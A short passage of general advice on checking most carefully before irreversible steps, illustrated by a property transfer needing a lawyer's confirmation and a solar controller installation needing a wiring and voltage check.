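Most procedures mix these kinds of steps, so it makes sense to apply the rule to each step and check most carefully just before the first one that could do lasting harm. The apartment's owner can send another letter if the first is wrong, but should have a lawyer confirm the waiting period before signing the transfer. The cabin's owner can mount the controller and move the refrigerator by trial and error, but should compare the wiring and the voltage reading with the manual before connecting the panel.
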